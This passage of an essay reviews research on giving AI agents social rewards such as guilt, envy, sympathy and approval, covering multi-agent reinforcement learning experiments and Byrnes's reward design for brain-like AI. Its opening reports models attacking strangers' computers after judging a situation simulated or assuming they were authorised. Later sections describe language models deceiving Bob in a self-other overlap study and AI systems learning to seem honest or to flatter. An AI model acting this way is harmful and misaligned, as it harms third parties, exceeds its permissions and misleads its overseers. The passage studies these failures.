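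Like Batson's experiments, this test changes the stakes for other people and checks whether behaviour changes. A model with strong concern for strangers should have become more careful as the chance of hurting them rose. Someone who thinks a gun has a one in ten chance of being loaded doesn't point it at a friend. The result counts against intrinsic care, at least in that model during that kind of task.

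It also resembles the behaviour of people who took $6 without clicking to see what the other person would get. Like them, Mythos 5 may have had some restraint that it dropped once it had an excuse, in this case the belief that the situation was simulated. But it may also have had no restraint and only written what its training had taught it to write before an attack.

The other models behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped at once when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests respect for permission, which is useful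 in an AI but isn't concern for the victim.

None of this closely matches the sociopath Byrnes predicts. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But using strangers' computers to finish an exercise is a limited form of the ruthlessness he describes. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated.

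Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the training. The biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the rewards weren't directly reinforcing it. Adding more training in good behaviour made it less common, so developers can evidently reduce this kind of recklessness once they know about it. But Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown how severe the problem was.

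## Artificial agents given social rewards

Developers of language models mostly reward answers that people approve of, which isn't the same as rewarding a model when somebody is better off. Researchers working with much smaller systems have put other agents' welfare directly into the reward and observed what the agents learned. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a simple social reward leads to concern for others. But most of them give the agent an accurate number for how its partner is doing, so they skip the step of learning this from simpler signals, like the warmth and the sight of a face that a baby starts with.

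### Guilt and envy among apple pickers

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested groups of five learning agents in two simple video games about apples. In Cleanup, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games.

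The researchers then changed the reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people turn down unfair offers:

u = r − αB − βA

Here r is what the agent has just earned. B is the average amount by which the other agents are ahead of it, counting any agent that isn't ahead as zero. A is the average amount by which it is ahead of them, calculated the same way. Both compare running totals of recent rewards, because two agents seldom eat an apple at the same moment. Hughes and colleagues call the α and β terms crude models of envy and guilt, respectively.

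The strongest results came with α, the weight on envy, at 5 and β, the weight on guilt, at 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. At every step while the gap lasts, guilt subtracts 0.4 from the leader's reward and envy subtracts 10 from the reward of each of the others.

Guilt worked in Cleanup, where groups ended up with two agents doing most of the cleaning. Envy worked in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it. The agents could fine each other, which took 1 unit of reward from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the agent receiving it, and the envious agent fined those that took too much. This saved the apples, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared, so these rewards seem to have helped partly by signaling damage early that would otherwise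 have shown up much later.

None of this requires the agents to care about anyone. In a side experiment, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Guilty agents gave away some of their own apples, which looks kinder, but they were rewarded for narrowing the gap, not for the other agent's welfare. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup depended on having enough of them in the group.

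### Seeing hunger and sharing it

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a reward for the partner's welfare itself. Its simplest world imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and its Partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 percent chance of falling to low at each step. The Possessor can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which makes the Partner's energy high.

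The agents want to reduce a number called the drive, which measures how far a body is from the state it should be in. It is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some versions the Possessor's drive also included its Partner's:

D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner), with w = 0.5

A single step in which the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy shows the effect of w. Passing the food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, which adds 1.47 to the Possessor's reward at w = 0.5. It also gives the Possessor a 10 percent chance of going hungry, which lowers its expected reward by 0.29. Sharing therefore raises the Possessor's expected reward at any w above 0.1, but at w = 0 the Possessor bears the risk of hunger and gains nothing.

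Yoshida and Man trained a Possessor that could see the Partner's energy but had no term for it in its drive, and it learned to share no more than one that couldn't see it. With the term, the Possessor shared. It overfed the Partner as a precaution if it couldn't see the Partner's energy, and passed food mainly when the Partner needed it if it could. The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of squares, and in an open field where an accident could immobilize either agent. In the field, one agent fetched food for its immobile companion and got it moving again.

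Seeing distress wasn't enough; the agent had to "feel" it, in the limited sense that the distress entered its own drive. This fits the evidence from psychopathy, where understanding other people's feelings doesn't lead to kindness. The single-step arithmetic already implies that a selfish Possessor has no reason to share. But the experiment also shows that ordinary reinforcement learning finds the helpful behaviour once the reward favours it, even when helping takes several steps.

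In another version, the Possessor couldn't directly observe the Partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expressions, then applied it to the Partner's expressions, much as Byrnes thinks people use their own feelings to read Zoe's. In the row of squares, the pair survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps when the Possessor's drive included this estimate of the Partner's energy, and for about 350 when the Possessor only observed the Partner. The pair also lasted more than 1,000 steps when the decoder was untrained and its estimates were essentially random, which Yoshida and Man can't yet explain.

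The method works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. No one has tested what the Possessor would do if it had a third button that permanently fixed a well-fed expression on the Partner's face. Pressing it would reduce a drive based on the expression just as feeding the Partner does, so a good learner would press it and keep the food, which an agent that cared about the Partner wouldn't do.

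### Predicting a partner and valuing it

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated understanding from caring in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agents play many rounds, predict each other's moves and choose by a weighted mixture of the two players' expected points:

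value = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

At λ = 0, strong and roughly equal concern on both sides produced cooperation, but better prediction of the partner did not. If one agent had much more concern than the other, the less caring agent exploited the other.

This follows from the payoffs. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 will cooperate in a single round whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can get 5 points every round while the agent gets none. Between 0.2 and 0.4, an agent that considers only one round should cooperate if its partner defects and defect if its partner cooperates. The real agents also planned ahead and chose with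 some randomness, so they didn't follow these thresholds exactly.

People protect themselves from exploitation by caring less about those who cheat them. Albarracin's group set their agents' level of concern, λ, by hand and kept it fixed, so the agents couldn't do this. The experiment shows the effects of a given level of concern but doesn't show how an agent might acquire it.

### Other agents as copies of oneself

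Reading a partner's reward directly is unrealistic, since nobody can directly experience how good an apple tastes to someone else. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then apply that prediction to what it saw happen to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

This was enough to produce cooperation in three games. In one of them, about half the group must give up 1 point each to pull a lever so that the rest can leave through a door and collect 10 points. Agents without social rewards never learned to pull the lever. Some of the agents that judged others by their own experience learned to pull it every time, because they could estimate the value of reaching the door from their own exits.

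Groups sometimes scored well while treating individual agents badly. In a version of Cleanup, the most productive agents had direct access to each other's rewards and were rewarded when the average was high, which doesn't depend on who gets the apples. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. When agents were penalized for inequality and judged how others were doing from their own experience, the group collected about 12 percent less, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

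Agents that disliked inequality did badly in other settings. In a version of Harvest where they could see each other's true rewards, their combined score averaged −1,935, because they nearly stopped harvesting or spent their time fining each other. The agents that had shared evenly in Cleanup stopped cooperating when they could see only the area around themselves. They still estimated each other's current rewards accurately, but their incomplete view led them to misjudge each other's prospects and react to inequalities that didn't exist.

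Mohamed and colleagues also tried making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Those two ate about as many apples as the others, even when agents could see the true rewards, so the group didn't take the difference in tastes into account. These agents can't do what Sotala does when he buys dolls for a friend despite having no interest in dolls himself. The problem would be much bigger for an AI that judged people's welfare by its own tastes, because people differ far more from an AI than these agents differ from each other.

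Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure the right strength for a social reward instead of choosing it by hand. They used data from 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and had rated their happiness along the way. A bad result for the partner seemed to lower people's happiness more if they had made the choice themselves. Mehta and Shah used the estimated difference, 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty for artificial agents. The agents then chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4 percent. Without the penalty, they chose it 10.1 percent of the time.

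The match is probably luck. The standard error of the estimate is 7.39, so the true difference could easily be zero or negative. The estimate is also in points on a happiness scale, and there is no obvious reason it should be the right multiplier for a loss of money. Mehta and Shah trained each kind of agent only once. Even a reliable match would show only that the agents took risks about as often as people do, and they could do that for different reasons.

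### Advice for a burglar

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models represent themselves and others in similar ways, an idea they took from research on empathy in the brain. They gave a model pairs of prompts, identical except that one was about "you" and the other about "Bob". They recorded the activity in one layer for each prompt and used gradient descent to reduce the average squared difference between the two.

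In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob are in a house, and both want to steal the same expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks the model where it is. The table shows how often each model sent Bob to the wrong room, and how often it deceived him after training in a differently worded story about a treasure hunt.

| Model | Burglar, before training | Burglar, after training | Treasure hunt, after training |
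|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. The training did little harm to their general ability, and they could still nearly always say where Bob thought an object was when he was wrong about its location. The two larger models had deceived Bob in almost every treasure hunt before training, so their improvement there is impressive, but Mistral barely improved.

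Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a small agent whose input showed which of two landmarks was the real goal, and rewarded it for luring another agent to the false one. After training for overlap, it behaved much more like an agent trained without a reward for deception, even though the reward for luring stayed in place.

The model's honesty towards Bob has a simpler explanation than concern for him. A model asked which room it would recommend to itself will presumably name the room with the expensive object. Training that makes the prompt about Bob produce the same activity should push the model towards giving him the same answer, whether or not it has any concern for him. The honest answer also helps Bob commit a burglary, so these tests can't show concern for his victim. Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta also applies here, because later training on tasks where the model's interests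 differ from a user's might teach it to separate the two again. Carauleanu's group acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and propose testing models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

*RLVER* (2025) describes something closer to a sympathy reward. A language model talks with another AI system that plays a user with feelings and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The language model's reward depends on the final score. Understanding the user's problem should raise the score, but flattery might raise it too. The simulated user has no life outside the conversation, so bad advice that sounds comforting never has consequences.

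To find out what an agent cares about, researchers need to observe it in more than one situation. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) found that they could reliably tell an agent's own rewards from its altruism by placing it in different groups. An agent that likes carrying food, for example, will carry it even when no one is hungry. Varying the group would be a useful addition to most of these experiments. However, the method assumes that agents weigh their own welfare against others', so if every group had a camera, it might mistake someone who returns wallets because of the camera for an altruist.

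### A reward function for a brain-like AI

Byrnes wants to give human-like social rewards to a much more capable kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he imagines that someone has worked out how the part of the brain that learns produces intelligence, and has built an AI that works the same way. This AI is already powerful and ruthless, and its programmers ask him what reward function to write. His answer has three ingredients.

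The AI needs concepts of human feelings, with labels that the reward code can read. Programmers could give the AI feelings of its own and let it learn to recognise them in others, as the Possessor does with expressions. Byrnes leans instead towards letting the AI watch a great many videos of people, then looking inside the network for the concepts it has formed and labelling them. But programmers would need a detailed theory of human emotions to label the concepts well, and Byrnes says nobody has one.

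The AI also has to apply these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Byrnes would use detectors for things like faces and speech, which engineers can already build, and probably add a small reward for paying attention to people.

Finally, the thought of someone's feelings has to trigger a reward. Videos could provide sympathy reward but not approval reward, because the people in them aren't thinking about the AI. To get approval reward, the AI would have to talk to real people who could be pleased or displeased with it. Unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire, programmers could choose whose approval counted by using software that recognises particular people.

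Byrnes would leave out the rewards for enemies' suffering and for picking fights by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". He argues that sympathy for victims would be enough to make an AI stand up to bullies, without any spite. But on his account, people read emotions by briefly simulating them, so an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it. A commenter on the proposal suspects that friendly and hostile drives come from the same processes and would be hard to separate. Hughes's results are another reason for caution, because envy did more than guilt to protect the apples in Harvest.

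### Bacteria and teddy bears

An AI built this way could care about the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria if its detectors missed them, or spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears if its detectors responded too readily. In humans, these detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about flies. People can also change their minds about an animal after reading an essay or because their friends have started to care about it, so good detectors at the start wouldn't guarantee that the AI would keep caring about the right things.

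An AI's concern for others might also have no clear cutoff. One commenter imagines an AI whose concern falls steeply with distance or ideological difference, so that it cares about foreigners, but very little.

Byrnes is inclined to have the AI care specifically about people and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. That preference would do little for animals on industrial farms, because treating them better would make food more expensive.

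A detector for faces and voices would also miss any being that had neither. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) addresses the more general problem of recognising which things in an environment are agents without being told. This is hard because, in principle, any random physical event could be an agent's action. The proposed solution uses an agent trained on a different task as a guide to how agents behave, so it may have trouble with agents that behave very differently from the guide.

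### Happiness by force

Sympathy reward could cause a worse problem by working exactly as designed. An AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, a much larger version of slipping an antidepressant into a friend's drink. Byrnes again relies on approval reward to prevent this, by making the AI proud to be the sort of AI that people admire.

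Byrnes worries that sympathy might still prevail. An AI that wanted maximum pleasure but also respected social norms might slowly change the norms until people accepted the drips. He also offers an optimistic reply, which is that an AI proud of respecting people could consider the long-term effects of its actions, notice that it was manipulating their culture, and stop.

He also argues that a sympathy reward of intermediate strength should make sympathy matter without taking over. With an extremely weak reward, the AI would ignore people's feelings, and with an extremely strong one, it would ignore everything else. This is plausible, but the workable range could be very narrow. When Albarracin and colleagues raised the concern of both players together in a prisoner's dilemma, the players shifted from defection to cooperation continuously but sharply. A small error in a social weight can therefore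 have a large effect, although a prisoner's dilemma can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

### Two ways to become a wine expert

Approval reward leads people to take pride in very different things, so the design also has to influence what the AI becomes proud of. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob may want to know about wine because his friends admire people who do, a route Byrnes calls "person-first". On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving the taste. He is excited to meet others who share his enthusiasm and starts to admire them, and approval reward then makes him proud to be someone they would admire.

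For an AI, the person-first route would mean rewarding it with the approval of a good person, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. Suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers, of which 90 are honest and 10 contain convincing falsehoods that he misses. All 100 seemed honest, so credit assignment will favour seeming honest over being honest. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest sooner, because any system that predicts how people will react has to learn how it comes across to them. This would undermine the idea of stopping training early to preserve good motives, since the bad ones would probably have formed first.

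He therefore prefers to start with something the AI likes for its own sake, and he suggests the love of understanding, which he credits for his own honesty. The love of understanding isn't a moral motive, and almost any capable AI would want to understand things because understanding is useful. But if it grew into pride in finding the truth and telling people even when they didn't want to hear it, he would like the AI to study how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI and explain the options to people.

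A love of understanding may not lead to honesty. Good poker players and fraudsters may also love working things out, and they use what they learn to deceive people. Byrnes says he is unsure of the mechanism. It might depend on the AI assuming that others enjoy the same things it does, in which case a clever AI would soon correct the mistake. But he suspects it depends on some interaction between thoughts that would persist as the AI became more intelligent, and he thinks this is important to settle. He also keeps some approval from real people in the design, because the AI has to want to share its insights with somebody.

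An AI's programmers have to decide how long to keep correcting its sense of what is good. If they never stop, it will eventually meet situations where their corrections are wrong, and it will learn the errors. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old corrections no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing, since that is roughly what happens with people.

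The plan is his current favourite, although he writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Testing the whole plan would require a brain-like AI, but researchers could test one part now by putting a small agent in a world with an evaluator who sometimes misses its lies, and seeing whether it learns to be honest before it learns to seem honest.
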